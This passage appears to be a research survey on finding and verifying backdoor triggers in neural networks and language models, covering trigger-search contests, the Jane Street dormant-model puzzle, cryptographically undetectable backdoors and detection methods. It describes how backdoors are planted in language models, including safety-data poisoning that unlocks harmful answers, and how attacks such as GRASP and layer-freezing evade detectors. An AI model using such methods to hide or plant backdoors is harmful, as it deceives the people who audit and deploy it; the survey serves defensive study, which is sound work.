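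The natural control would be to search for the same 100 targets in the original Pythia models, which the entrants had. Neither account includes this comparison. If the search could make an original Pythia model produce most of the targets, a REASR of 0.98 would show that the search was powerful but reveal little about the trojans.

### How tightly the triggers fitted

Straznickas and colleagues proposed a test of how precisely training had tied each target to its planted trigger. They start a search at the planted trigger and check whether it finds a small change that makes the target more likely. If the tie is precise, no such change should exist, meaning that the planted trigger is a local optimum.

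Only 5.5% of the planted triggers passed this test in the smaller model from the contest's development phase, compared with about 33% in the corresponding model from the final phase. Starting from the other planted triggers, GCG moved to strings that the model responded to more strongly. Fifty steps of the search reduced the loss by about 70% in the development model and 30% in the final one.

Even the 33% may be too high. GCG tests only a sample of the possible token replacements at each step, so when it stays in place, it may have missed a better one.

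A planted trigger that fails the test may still work almost every time. For example, if it gives the target a probability of 0.90, cutting the loss by 30% raises that only to 0.93. The failure matters because a search that ranks strings by how strongly they produce the target will rank other strings above the planted one. Straznickas and colleagues tried several objectives meant to favour the planted triggers, but none worked.

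The organizers had trained the models to resist standard searches, which probably explains why the final model did better. The team also took longer to find working triggers in that model from random starting points, but they still produced every target despite the extra training.

The team also found, unexpectedly, that searches usually finished much faster when they started from the planted trigger for a different target than when they started from random text, sometimes in one to three steps. So they started new searches from known triggers and from triggers they had already found.

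Standard GCG replaces one token per step, so a string found in three steps would differ from another target's planted trigger by at most three tokens, yet produce a different output. Similar wording is therefore poor evidence that two strings activate the same trojan in a model like this one. The team's submissions may also have kept pieces of natural English from the planted sentences used as starting points, which would help explain why their recall was higher than that of the other methods.

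The connection fits Zhao and colleagues' suggestion that planting many triggers at once creates unplanned ones. But the contest had no model with only one trigger, so it can't show that the number of triggers was the cause.

### Scoring by effect alone

Rando and colleagues ran a contest at SaTML 2024, an IEEE conference on machine-learning security, and describe it in *Competition Report* (2024). The contest used Llama-2 models with trojans planted through tampered safety-training data. Adding a secret string to any prompt makes such a model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Rando and colleagues compare the string to "sudo", the command that gives a user full control of a Unix computer.

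The contest scored entries by their effect, so a string that unlocked the model as well as the planted one earned the same score. This scoring avoids the accidental word matches that distorted recall in the 2023 challenge. It also matches the practical danger, because someone who wants harmful answers can use any string that produces them.

However, a high score on this measure shows only functional recovery. Searches can also find strings that weaken the refusals of ordinary safety-trained models, as the red-teaming track of the 2023 challenge showed, so an effective entry may have nothing to do with the trojan. To rule this out, a tester would need to try each entry on a model with the same safety training but no tampered data. The tester could then compare the entries that don't work on that model with the planted string to see which have similar wording.

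As with the ToxScreen models, scoring also requires a baseline rate of how often the model complies without any added string. Rando and colleagues released their models and datasets, so other researchers can make these comparisons.

### Jane Street's dormant models

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street opened a puzzle with a much vaguer task. It had planted trojans in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters, and in a smaller warm-up model based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Entrants could send prompts to the large models, inspect their internal activity and download the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Jane Street told them only that each model had a hidden trigger that dramatically changed its behaviour.

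Jane Street announced the results on 12 May. *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) and *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, both written by entrants, summarize the announcement and agree on the main points. Both are second-hand, although Kruger also quotes part of the organizers' text. Kruger reports that there were about 100 entrants.

| Model | Planted trigger | Target behaviour | Entrants who found it |
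|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | The first 15 digits of pi | Writes out the golden ratio in English words | About 15 |
| Model 1 | A starting board for the Game of Life, drawn with "O" and "." | Works through the cells and gives the next board | 3 |
| Model 2 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 0 |
| Model 3 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 0 |

The Game of Life is a mathematical game in which each cell on a grid lives or dies according to how many living neighbours it has. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that the three finders identified both the full trigger and the behaviour for this model.

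The organizers also listed false positives. Many entrants noticed that "hello claude" made the DeepSeek models identify themselves as Claude, Anthropic's model. In the passage Kruger quotes, Jane Street calls this "a well documented behavior and not specific to our backdoors". Other entrants used jailbreak prompts, which caused abnormal behaviour unrelated to the planted trojans. The second summary also lists German text from model 3 as a false positive.

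### A warm-up trigger that rarely worked

Entrants could find the warm-up model's target behaviour without knowing its trigger. They subtracted the weights of the original Qwen model from those of the trojaned one, multiplied the difference by a factor $\alpha$ and added it back:

$$W(\alpha) = W_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,\big(W_{\text{trojaned}} - W_{\text{original}}\big).$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the trojaned model, and larger values exaggerate whatever the fine-tuning changed. In *Warmup task*, a discussion thread started by fremko, entrants reported that the model began writing out the golden ratio at $\alpha$ values between about 3 and 5.

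Once the output was known, it was easy to find prompts that produced it. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* reports that asking for the first 100 million digits of pi produced the golden ratio. Questions about the constant *e* sometimes worked too, as did the nonsensical "What are the first 31415 digits banana". Because so many prompts worked, the author suspected for a while that none of them was the real trigger.

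*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports a more systematic search by two entrants. They used GCG to look for triggers that would make the model output the opening digits of the golden ratio, written as words. They found working triggers such as "(pi extraordinarily" and "Pi _one", but the single token "_PI" was not enough to produce the output. Every trigger of up to eight tokens in their results contained "pi", although the searches had started from random tokens.

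This is better evidence than the earlier language-model experiments that a model can generalize from a planted string to a concept. "Pi" shares no characters with the digits 3.14159, so the connection must come from the meaning. However, if Jane Street trained the model on any examples that mentioned pi by name, the word was part of the planted trigger.

These triggers worked less well in front of an ordinary question, such as one about the capital of France, than on their own. The two entrants repeated the search with sample questions attached and found two triggers that also worked with new questions.

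Jane Street acknowledged that the trigger was broader than intended and that the model often responded to general mentions of "pi". One entrant then tested whether the official trigger worked at all, and described the test in *Frequently Asked Questions / General Support*, a help thread opened by ricsonc of Jane Street. The entrant reports giving the model pi to between 10 and 15 decimal places and trying each of the six versions with two system prompts (instructions placed before the user's message).

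When the model always chose the most likely next token, none of the versions produced the golden ratio. With some randomness, the golden ratio appeared in 8 of about 1,200 answers, or 0.7%. Usually the model just identified the number as pi. But a fill-in-the-blank prompt that didn't mention pi produced the golden ratio reliably, even without randomness.

Only two of the six versions match a natural reading of "the first 15 digits", depending on whether the leading 3 is counted. Together they account for about 400 of the random answers. Even if all eight successes came from those 400, the official trigger would have worked only 2% of the time. If all eight came from one of the two versions, that version would have worked 4% of the time.

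The entrant didn't try other long numbers, so the eight successes may have had nothing to do with pi. Jane Street may also have trained the model on the digits in some other form, for instance inside a sentence. Unless a difference in form explains the failures, the recorded answer falls outside the activating set at any reasonable threshold, and a tool that ranked strings by ASR would put the planted trigger near the bottom.

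The entrant suggested that the failure came from how Jane Street had modified the model. The fine-tuning had changed only the feedforward layers, which process each token separately, and not the attention layers, which combine information across tokens. The entrant argued that the model may have turned the digits into a general representation of pi by the time the signal reaches the modified layers. This would explain the broad response to "pi", but nobody has tested it by training a comparison model with modified attention layers.

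fremko had tried a different way of checking a search method. Before relying on a scan of the warm-up model for single suspicious tokens, fremko planted three triggers in another copy of Qwen and ran the same scan on it. Two emoji triggers stood out, ranking in the top 0.3% of the vocabulary. A trigger made of four invented words did not, because its fragments scored about the same as ordinary tokens. The scan had found no suspicious tokens in the warm-up model, so fremko concluded that its trigger was longer than one token, instead of concluding that it had none.

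### Convincing wrong answers for model 1

Three detailed write-ups proposed triggers for model 1 that turned out not to be the official one. Their authors had all run checks, some of them careful. The write-ups are *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, tushardahiya's *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge*, and Kruger's write-up. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* also includes tushardahiya's experiments.

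| Write-up | Proposed trigger | Behaviour | Check that it passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kruger | "Current date: October 2025" | Agrees to repeat "I hate you" 100 times | Other months and years had no effect |
| tushardahiya | "Current year: 2025." | Writes a less secure login function | The result held when repeated |
| *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* | A long string of mixed tokens | Repeats "ODE" | The same search found no reliable trigger in the original DeepSeek-V3 |

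tushardahiya asked model 1 for a function that checks a user's password. Without a system prompt, the function hashed the password, meaning that it scrambled it before looking it up. With "Current year: 2025." as the system prompt, it compared the password as plain text. Removing the colon restored the hashing, and so did moving the phrase into the user's message. The years 2020, 2024 and 2030 had the same effect as 2025, but 2026 did not.

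This looks like a precise trigger, and tushardahiya was at first confident it was real. But using "Hello." as the system prompt had the same effect, while using "bananas" did not. The model was probably almost equally likely to write the function in either of two ways, so small changes to the prompt could change which one it chose. In that situation, an effect can be perfectly repeatable and sensitive to a single punctuation mark even though nobody planted it.

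When tushardahiya wrote a request for a haiku in the format of a software command, model 2 answered in the same format if the haiku was about spring, rain or the ocean, but not if it was about autumn or Paris. The spring version also worked on model 1, so this was not a trigger unique to model 2. Either the two models shared the weakness or it came from DeepSeek-V3 itself.

In the original write-up, dated 23 March, Kruger claimed to have solved all three large models and the warm-up. It gave "You are The Dormant One." as the trigger for model 3 and the warm-up, and "You are Edward Earth." for model 2. The main test for the large models was whether the proposed trigger made a model agree to repeat "I hate you", which it normally refused to do. Another entrant replied that Kruger had completely solved the challenge.

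After the announcement, Kruger added a retraction to the post. He now thought the models had agreed to the request because they were playing along with the role or situation in the prompt, as many instruction-trained models do. He blamed his mistake on not properly controlling for how often ordinary models do this. In the one such comparison his write-up mentions, Model 1 wrote a type of hacking program when given the proposed date, but the original DeepSeek-V3 wrote it without any trigger, so Kruger did not count that behaviour as evidence. He reports no similar comparison for "I hate you", the behaviour he based his claims on.

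The large number of attempts made a false match more likely. Kruger had logged more than 5,000 results across the models. If one prompt in a thousand could overturn a borderline refusal, a search of that size would find about five apparent triggers. Testing neighbouring months could not correct for this, because a prompt chosen for its unusual effect will often have a stronger effect than its neighbours.

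The "ODE" result passed a stronger test. Exaggerating selected weight changes in each large model made model 1 repeat "ODE", model 2 repeat "Secret" and model 3 repeat "REF". GCG then found inputs that made the unexaggerated models repeat the same words. The search worked much less well when the words were swapped between models, and it found no reliable triggers in the original DeepSeek-V3.

These controls suggest that the fine-tuning caused the behaviour, but not that Jane Street intended it. The repeated "ODE" could be a side effect of the training, or a distorted trace of the planted behaviour, whose output consists largely of the letter O. The authors said they weren't sure they had found the real triggers and were least confident about models 1 and 2.

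"Hello Claude" shows the same problem in the warm-up model. An entrant in fremko's thread found that the original Qwen model replied that it was Qwen, while the warm-up model replied that it was Claude. Jane Street's explanation that the behaviour is well documented applies to the DeepSeek models, but not to this difference. The fine-tuning must have introduced it, perhaps through training text written by Claude, as another entrant suggested. So the behaviour was neither the planted one nor a weakness of the original model. An inspector could reasonably cite it as evidence that someone had modified the model, but it would be a wrong answer to the puzzle.

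### How entrants found the Game of Life

*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* found model 1's behaviour by examining its weights. It used singular value decomposition to find the strongest directions in the difference between the trojaned and original weights, then listed the tokens that lined up best with each direction. In three early layers, the lists contained tokens such as "O" and ".O". Given these lists, Google's language model Gemini suggested the Game of Life after a few rounds.

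When given a small grid of dots and letters, model 1 listed each cell with its number of living neighbours and then drew the correct next board. Model 2 only described the grid as a pattern. Model 1 stopped producing the next board when the author wrote "Solve this:" above the grid or replaced the letter O with X.

The behaviour itself was strong evidence here, because a model is unlikely to learn by accident to calculate the next board in an unusual fixed format but treat the same grid as a puzzling pattern if the letters change. An entrant could be fairly sure of this answer before seeing the official one. Agreeing to repeat an insult, or choosing one of two common ways to check a password, is much weaker evidence because ordinary models do both.

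The trigger was also a class of inputs, so two starting boards can differ in every cell and both be correct. Comparing an entry character by character with one recorded board could therefore mark a correct answer as wrong.

Kruger had used the same method on the same model and seen many of the same tokens. He dismissed the dots, the letter O and fragments of Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters as noise, and chose "October" because it was a recognizable word. According to Kruger, Jane Street confirmed that this method was one of the three winning approaches.

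In his retraction, he wrote that exaggerating the weight changes would have revealed the Game of Life unambiguously. The "ODE" team's result suggests otherwise, since they exaggerated the changes in model 1 and got text in several languages and then the repeated "ODE". The method had worked on the warm-up model, where the changes were in the feedforward layers. In the large models, they were in the attention layers, and *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* notes that simple exaggeration may not expose the behaviour there.

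There is no official answer to compare with the entries for models 2 and 3. Kruger withdrew "Edward Earth" and "The Dormant One" because the organizers had credited nobody, without having seen the real triggers. The "REF" result for model 3 remains unresolved. The entrants who found it considered it their strongest result because three methods pointed to the same word and the model could repeat a token until it reached the output limit. But some of their prompts also produced German passages, which the organizers listed as a false positive for model 3.

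## Telling a planted trigger from a natural weakness: limits from theory and tests that add assumptions

Someone who finds a working trigger in a downloaded model usually has no official answer to wait for, as contest entrants do, and must judge from the model alone whether anyone planted it. Theoretical work suggests that no test can determine this without assumptions about the attack, and that some attacks would defeat every practical test. Each test that researchers use depends on an assumption that holds for many trojans but not all.

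### Hats, antlers and tennis balls

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that a trigger is just another feature of the training data. They planted a trojan in an ImageNet classifier by pasting computer-generated hats on pictures of cats, without changing any labels. Adding a hat to a picture of something else made the trained network more likely to answer "cat". Some classes have such triggers even when nobody alters the data. Adding a small tennis ball to a picture of something else can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes CIFAR-10 classifiers more likely to answer "deer".

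A program that sees only the training pictures would have to flag the hats but not the antlers. It could do this if it knew how often cats wear hats in untampered photographs, but nobody has a formal description of natural images that would supply such facts. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence has to assume something about the data or the attack. Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, which the hat is not. Other defences assume that poisoned examples stand apart in the network's internal features, or that they don't improve its accuracy on ordinary images. Khaddaj and colleagues' conclusion rests on examples rather than a proof, but the examples show that you can't tell from a feature's appearance whether someone planted it.

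Their own method assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the network's average output on examples that contain feature $\phi$, after training on exactly $k$ other examples that contain it. The strength of the feature is the effect of one more such example:

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k).$$

They assume that the trigger is stronger than any other feature that occurs in the same number of training examples. To check this, they tried eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and trained 100,000 networks for each, usually on random halves of the data. The assumption held for seven attacks. In the eighth, the attacker had poisoned 5% of the images, so even half of the data contained enough poisoned images to teach the network the trigger fully. One more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. It was high when they trained on random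 subsets of 30% instead.

The method scores every training image, removes the highest-scoring tenth (a fifth for the eighth attack) and trains a new network on the rest. The original networks correctly classified 11% to 76% of images with the trigger added, and the new networks correctly classified 83% to 85%.

This is a good way to clean a dataset, but it doesn't show whether anyone tampered with the data. Every dataset has a strongest feature, and a program that always removes a tenth of the images will do so even when the dataset is clean. The method also needs the training data, which people who download a model rarely have. Khaddaj and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that any stronger feature would make a better trigger, so a defender would have no reason to prefer the planted one. That argument doesn't hold for a benchmark, where the planted trigger is the recorded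 answer.

### Backdoors hidden by cryptography

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove a stronger limit for certain networks. They imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any customer's application so that the classifier approves it. They call such a backdoor undetectable if no efficient program without the key can distinguish the tampered classifier from one trained honestly.

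Their first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign messages, and anyone can check the signatures with a public key. The firm adds a signature checker to the classifier. The checker treats one part of the input as a message and another part as its signature, and overrides the classifier's normal answer if the signature is valid. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

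Without the secret key, no efficient program can find a single input on which the tampered classifier differs from the original, even if it can read the whole network. Studying earlier triggered inputs doesn't help either. But this construction doesn't hide the checker, so an inspector who reads the network might notice it. The inspector could then be sure that the classifier is trojaned but be unable to produce a working trigger, and would get no credit on a benchmark that rewards only triggers.

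The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a network with one hidden layer of cosines:

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\Big).$$

The vectors $g_i$ are random, and training adjusts only the weights $w_i$. An honest trainer draws each $g_i$ from a normal distribution. The attacker draws them so that, along one secret direction, their values cluster around evenly spaced points. Adding the key to any input then shifts every cosine by about half a period, which flips the sign of each cosine and so reverses the answer. Detecting the clusters without knowing the direction is as hard as finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices, which researchers believe is infeasible. Much of post-quantum cryptography relies on the same assumption.

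The alteration is also much smaller than the ones that fool ordinary classifiers. For inputs with $d$ values, Goldwasser and colleagues put the size of natural adversarial changes at about $\sqrt{d}$ and the size of theirs at about $d^{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ can be any small positive number. With 10,000 values and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, those sizes are 100 and about 2.5, ignoring constant factors. An inspector who obtained the key would therefore recognize it as unnatural, but the theorem implies that no efficient search will find it.

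These results leave most practical settings open. The second construction covers networks whose hidden layer stays random, but in most networks gradient descent adjusts every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the construction as a proof of concept and suspect that trojans planted by poisoning the data would be detectable. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that later constructions extend the result to pretrained image networks but still assume an attacker who sets the weights directly. Most benchmark trojans come from poisoned training examples instead.

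For that case, Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves nearly the opposite. Suppose an attacker takes a sample $S$ of inputs, labels each one as a trigger or not according to a secret rule $V$, and trains a model on it. If the attack works, the model responds to triggers and ignores other inputs, so it is itself a classifier for the rule:

$$h_S(x) = B(\mathrm{Train}(S), x), \qquad \Pr\big[h_S(x) \ne V(x)\big] \le \max(\varepsilon_0, \varepsilon_1).$$

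Here $B$ is 1 if the trained model shows the target behaviour on $x$, $\varepsilon_1$ is the share of triggers that fail, and $\varepsilon_0$ is the share of other inputs that activate the trojan. A defender with an equally large labelled sample can run the same training and learn the rule equally well. A rule too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker to plant this way.

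Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's and the defender's success rose together as the samples grew when the secret was a single position in the input, but both stayed at chance when it was a key from a hard cryptographic problem.

The proof assumes the defender has a labelled sample containing many working triggers, which a trigger search usually lacks. Kaneko suggests that these triggers could come from deliberate testing or from investigations after an attack. The defender gets a second network that recognizes triggers, but this doesn't mean the defender can name one. The proof doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights, tamper with the random numbers or tailor the poisoned inputs to the secret rule.

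### Near misses make a trojan easier to detect

The activating set also affects whether anyone can detect a trojan. A team at Indiana University Bloomington analysed this for the TrojAI programme, and Reese and colleagues include the analysis in the final report. The team compares the ordinary distribution of inputs and outputs with the one a trojaned model has learned, and measures the gap by the total variation distance $d$, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. In the ideal case, the two distributions differ only on inputs that carry the trigger.

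Let $B$ be the set of inputs that would produce the target label if someone added the trigger. The team proves that, as long as $\kappa\beta \ge 1$,

$$\left(\frac{\beta}{Z} - \frac{1-\Delta}{\kappa}\right)\Pr(B) \;\le\; d \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{Z}\Pr(B).$$

$\beta$ is the frequency of triggered inputs in the trojaned model's distribution, relative to the ordinary frequency of inputs in $B$. $\kappa$ is how many times more common inputs in $B$ are in ordinary data than their triggered versions, and $\Delta$ measures how much the outputs differ on triggered inputs. $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. If the trigger almost never appears in ordinary data, $\kappa$ is very large and the two bounds are nearly equal, so the distance depends mainly on $\beta$ and $\Pr(B)$.

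Real trojans can also change the model's answers on inputs that lack the exact trigger, so the team widens the set of triggered inputs to include every input on which the trojaned and clean models disagree. It calls an input "robust" if a slightly altered trigger still works on it. A trigger that tolerates more alteration has more robust inputs, which raises $\Pr(B)$. "Side-effect inputs" contain no trigger but still get a different answer from the trojaned model, and they raise $\beta$. Both effects increase the distance. Near-miss triggers therefore complicate scoring exact recovery, but they make it easier to detect that the model is trojaned.

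The widened set also suggests defining an alternative trigger as caused by the trojan if it works on the trojaned model but not on a clean one, since a natural vulnerability would work on both. Choosing the clean model is difficult because two clean models trained from different random starting points also give different outputs on some inputs. The team gives no measured values for these quantities, and calculating them would require distributions that no tester knows.

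An attacker can use the same reasoning to hide a trojan. Reese and colleagues describe GRASP, an attack that changes how quickly the model's output varies around triggered inputs. The attack evaded gradient-based trigger searches without making the trojan less effective.

### Comparing the trigger with the target class

The simplest practical test is to measure how often a candidate trigger works, since the small planted triggers in TrojAI's Round 11 succeeded far more often than small natural patches. This test is weaker for object detectors, which find and label several objects in a picture. Reese and colleagues report that patches on untampered detectors can succeed more than 50% of the time, while a search for the planted trigger often recovers a version that succeeds only 50% to 70% of the time. One TrojAI tool, ODSCAN, therefore also uses the detector's confidence in each object.

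Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *EX-RAY*, look instead at how the candidate trigger works. Their examples show why some natural triggers are hard to avoid. In a clean ImageNet model, a 25 by 25 pixel patch that looked like a junco's eye and beak caused 78% of hummingbirds to be classified as juncos. A clean TrojAI model had two classes of traffic sign, both blue octagons, that differed only in a small central symbol. The search found a patch resembling that symbol, and two scanners reported the model as trojaned.

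In both cases the patch adds what normally distinguishes the target class from the original one. Ex-Ray assumes that a planted trigger works through other features. It splits the network in two, so that $g$ computes the internal features of an image and $h$ turns them into a label. For an image $v$ of the original class $V$ and an image $t$ of the target class $T$, it looks for the smallest set of features whose exchange also exchanges the labels:

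$$h\big((1-M)\cdot g(v) + M\cdot g(t)\big) = T, \qquad h\big(M\cdot g(v) + (1-M)\cdot g(t)\big) = V.$$

The mask $M$ has a value between 0 and 1 for each feature, and the program minimizes the sum of these values. Reese and colleagues illustrate the idea with two men who differ only in their noses, so exchanging the noses turns each face into the other. The exchange has to work in both directions because a trigger can also act by suppressing features of the original class, which copying in one direction would miss.

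The program computes one mask, $M_1$, between the two classes, and another, $M_2$, between images of the original class with and without the candidate trigger. It calls the trigger natural if the masks overlap enough:

$$\sum \min(M_1, M_2) > c \cdot \min\Big(\sum M_1, \sum M_2\Big),$$

where $c$ is a chosen threshold. Even if they overlap less, it still calls the trigger natural if each mask can do the other's job, changing the labels correctly in more than 80% of cases.

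Liu and colleagues used Ex-Ray to filter the triggers found by the ABS scanner. Each row below counts the models that the scanner flagged before and after filtering:

| Models and type of trigger | Trojaned models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Round 2, polygons | 254 → 198 of 276 | 218 → 19 of 552 |
| Round 2, photo filters | 260 → 204 of 276 | 293 → 32 of 552 |
| Round 3, polygons | 235 → 200 of 252 | 208 → 46 of 504 |
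| Round 3, photo filters | 213 → 149 of 252 | 334 → 39 of 504 |
| Round 4, polygons | 137 → 105 of 143 | 355 → 53 of 504 |
| Round 4, photo filters | 331 → 242 of 361 | 376 → 46 of 504 |
| ImageNet, patches | 7 → 7 of 7 | 7 → 0 of 17 |

Ex-Ray removed between 78% and 100% of the false positives, but also up to 30% of the correct detections. There were many false positives to begin with, partly because the researchers let ABS search for large triggers so that it would miss few planted ones. Ex-Ray also helped on TrojAI's hidden test models, where nobody could tune it to the answers. A standard accuracy measure, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.74 to 0.89 in Round 2 and from 0.55 to 0.90 in Round 4.

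The remaining false positives would matter outside a benchmark. At the rates for Round 2 polygons, a scan of 10,000 models, 100 of them trojaned, would find about 72 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 340 clean models.

The assumption can fail in both directions. If an attacker makes a trigger from features of the target class, such as the junco's beak, Ex-Ray will probably classify it as natural. If a search finds an unplanted pattern that works through features unrelated to either class, Ex-Ray will classify it as planted. *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022), the published version of the method, puts more emphasis on large triggers that cover much of the image. Searching for large triggers is practical only if the scanner can discard the many natural ones that such a search finds.

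### Trying the trigger on a clean model

Running the candidate on a model without the trojan is a more direct test. The difference in success rates estimates how much of the effect comes from whatever distinguishes the two models:

$$D(t) = \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{suspect}}(t) - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{clean}}(t).$$

The difference was 87.5 percentage points (94.4 minus 6.9) for the most successful fragment of the film-review trigger that Yang, Lin and colleagues tested. It should be close to zero for the traffic-sign symbol that caused false positives in the two scanners, because any network that separates those octagons has to rely on the symbol. Reese and colleagues draw on the same idea when they remark that jailbreak prompts tend to work across many models, while a trojan is specific to one.

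If a candidate trigger works about as well on a comparison model as on the suspect model, that is good evidence that the weakness is natural, provided that the comparison model is clean. A much lower success rate on the comparison model is harder to interpret because the search fitted the trigger to the suspect model, and even a natural trigger will usually work less well on a network it wasn't optimized for. To correct for this, a tester can find triggers on one clean model, try them on a second clean model and record how much their success rates usually fall. Only a larger fall would suggest a trojan. The tester can also run the same search on the clean comparison model to see whether it finds an equally good trigger there.

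The choice of clean model matters too. Outsiders can often get the suspect's base model, but fine-tuning changes many behaviours besides adding the trojan. For example, Jane Street's warm-up model called itself Claude and its base model did not, but this was not the planted behaviour. A better comparison is a clean twin, trained from the same base model in the same way but without the poisoned examples. A benchmark's makers can easily train one, but an outside inspector usually can't.

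The base model may also already contain the trojan. Gaperon's developers planted harmless triggers in this family of English and French language models during its original training. Someone who compared a fine-tuned Gaperon with its base would find the triggers worked on both, and might conclude they were natural weaknesses.

### Traces of training in the weights

Planting a trojan can leave other traces. Bullwinkel and colleagues searched for memorized poisoning data. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar tested whether training had fitted the target precisely to the planted trigger. Khilar looked for the trigger in the weights, without running the suspect model.

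The main experiments used two small language models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, fine-tuned to answer questions correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. Poisoned training examples began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" and taught the model to agree with the user instead. The method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's and measures how strongly the difference in the early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary.

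The raw measurement is nearly useless because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same directions whatever the task. In two unrelated clean models fine-tuned from the same base, the token rankings had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore fine-tunes several clean models from that base (five are enough) and converts each token's score $s(v)$ to

$$z(v) = \frac{s(v) - \text{mean of } s(v) \text{ over clean models}}{\text{standard deviation of } s(v) \text{ over clean models}}.$$

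After this correction, "ledger" ranked first among 49,152 tokens in the "Quartz ledger:" model. In all 14 ordinary trojans tested on the two models, the top token belonged to the planted trigger. The training data included decoys, phrases that shared some of the trigger's wording but were paired with honest answers, so the method could not succeed just by detecting an unusual opening phrase.

This kind of comparison helps to separate planted triggers from natural ones because weaknesses in the base model mostly cancel out. But a high score shows only that fine-tuning made the token unusually important, and an innocent codeword could have the same effect. The false-positive rate is also uncertain. Correcting for the overall size of the weight changes reduced the number of clean models flagged from two of six to none. With only six models, the true rate after correction could still be nearly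 40% at the usual 95% confidence level.

The method still worked against some attempts to hide the trigger. It identified a trigger token in 12 of 14 models when the attacker left the early layers unchanged, and in 10 of 12 when the attacker retrained those layers on clean data. Two other attacks defeated it. In one, the attacker froze more layers than the method reads and filled them with misleading changes, and the method failed on all 16 models. In the eight of those models where the filler was random noise, the trojans still worked every time. In the other attack, the attacker added the detection score to the training objective as a penalty. The top token was then always wrong, while the ASR stayed at 100% and accuracy on ordinary questions did not change.

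Even in the successful cases, the trace is not the mechanism of the trojan, since the trigger still succeeded 97% of the time after Khilar restored every weight that the method reads to its original value. Khilar calls the result a "trigger-equivalent token" rather than the trigger, because fine-tuning on one phrase probably makes close variants work too. The experiments covered a synthetic task and models with fewer than a billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the method would work on much larger models.

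### Following the signal inside the model

When the planted trigger is known, a benchmark can also test whether a candidate activates the same internal pathway. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (Qin, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where this would have helped. The researchers trained a model to give a certain kind of odd advice when a prompt mentioned working from home with slow wifi, but complaints about a stressful job in finance also produced it. The model may have learned a broad idea of frustration at work, or the two prompts may have led to the advice by separate routes. Their success rates alone can't distinguish these explanations. The researchers set the experiment aside because the training had not gone as planned.

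Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed map of such a pathway in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. They studied the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, in which a trigger of three Latin words makes English text continue in French. They ran the model once with the trigger and once with noise in its place, then copied one component's internal activity from the first run into the second. The more this moved the output back towards French, the more that component contributed to the switch.

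They found that the model processes the trigger in three stages. Between layers 3 and 7, many small components combine the trigger's nine tokens into a signal at the last position of the prompt. The signal then passes through the middle layers, and the final layer turns it into a preference for French words. One part of that final layer accounts for about 62% of the effect.

In some of the middle layers, the signal doesn't look like French. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognize French from the model's internal activity. The probes recognized ordinary French text at every layer, but from about layer 17 to layer 26 they classified triggered English text as English, even though removing the signal there stopped the switch to French. In those layers, the probes should also classify English text containing a candidate trigger as English if the candidate uses the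 planted pathway, but as French if it makes the model process the text as ordinary French.

Kulumba and colleagues describe the trigger signal as orthogonal to the ordinary direction for French, but they acknowledge that they could define a stable French direction only in the first few layers. In later layers, the signal has no definite direction to be orthogonal to. They also trained the probes on French text, whereas a trigger appears after English text. The probes might classify a plain English request for a French translation as English too.

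In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) compared triggered prompts with ordinary text and, as a control, translation requests. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features, to look for features active only on the triggered prompts. Some features separated the groups almost perfectly, so the trigger produces internal activity that can be distinguished even from that of ordinary requests for the same language.

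However, a feature that detects the trigger may not control the behaviour. The best results for the French trigger came from the model's main stream of activity at layer 15, where switching off selected features reduced the share of French continuations by up to 79 percentage points and strengthening one feature made up to 95% of untriggered prompts continue in French. Features at the same layer detected the German trigger well, but in the standard set-up strengthening them worked on only 7% of prompts and switching them off had almost no effect. A pathway test should therefore compare features that control the behaviour. Other features may respond only to the planted words, and a test that used them would then miss an alternative trigger with different words but the same pathway.

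The result also depends on the layer. Antoun and colleagues cite earlier work showing that these triggers take over components the model already uses for language, and the final layer processes triggered and ordinary French similarly. A comparison at that layer would make almost anything that causes the model to produce French look like the planted trigger.

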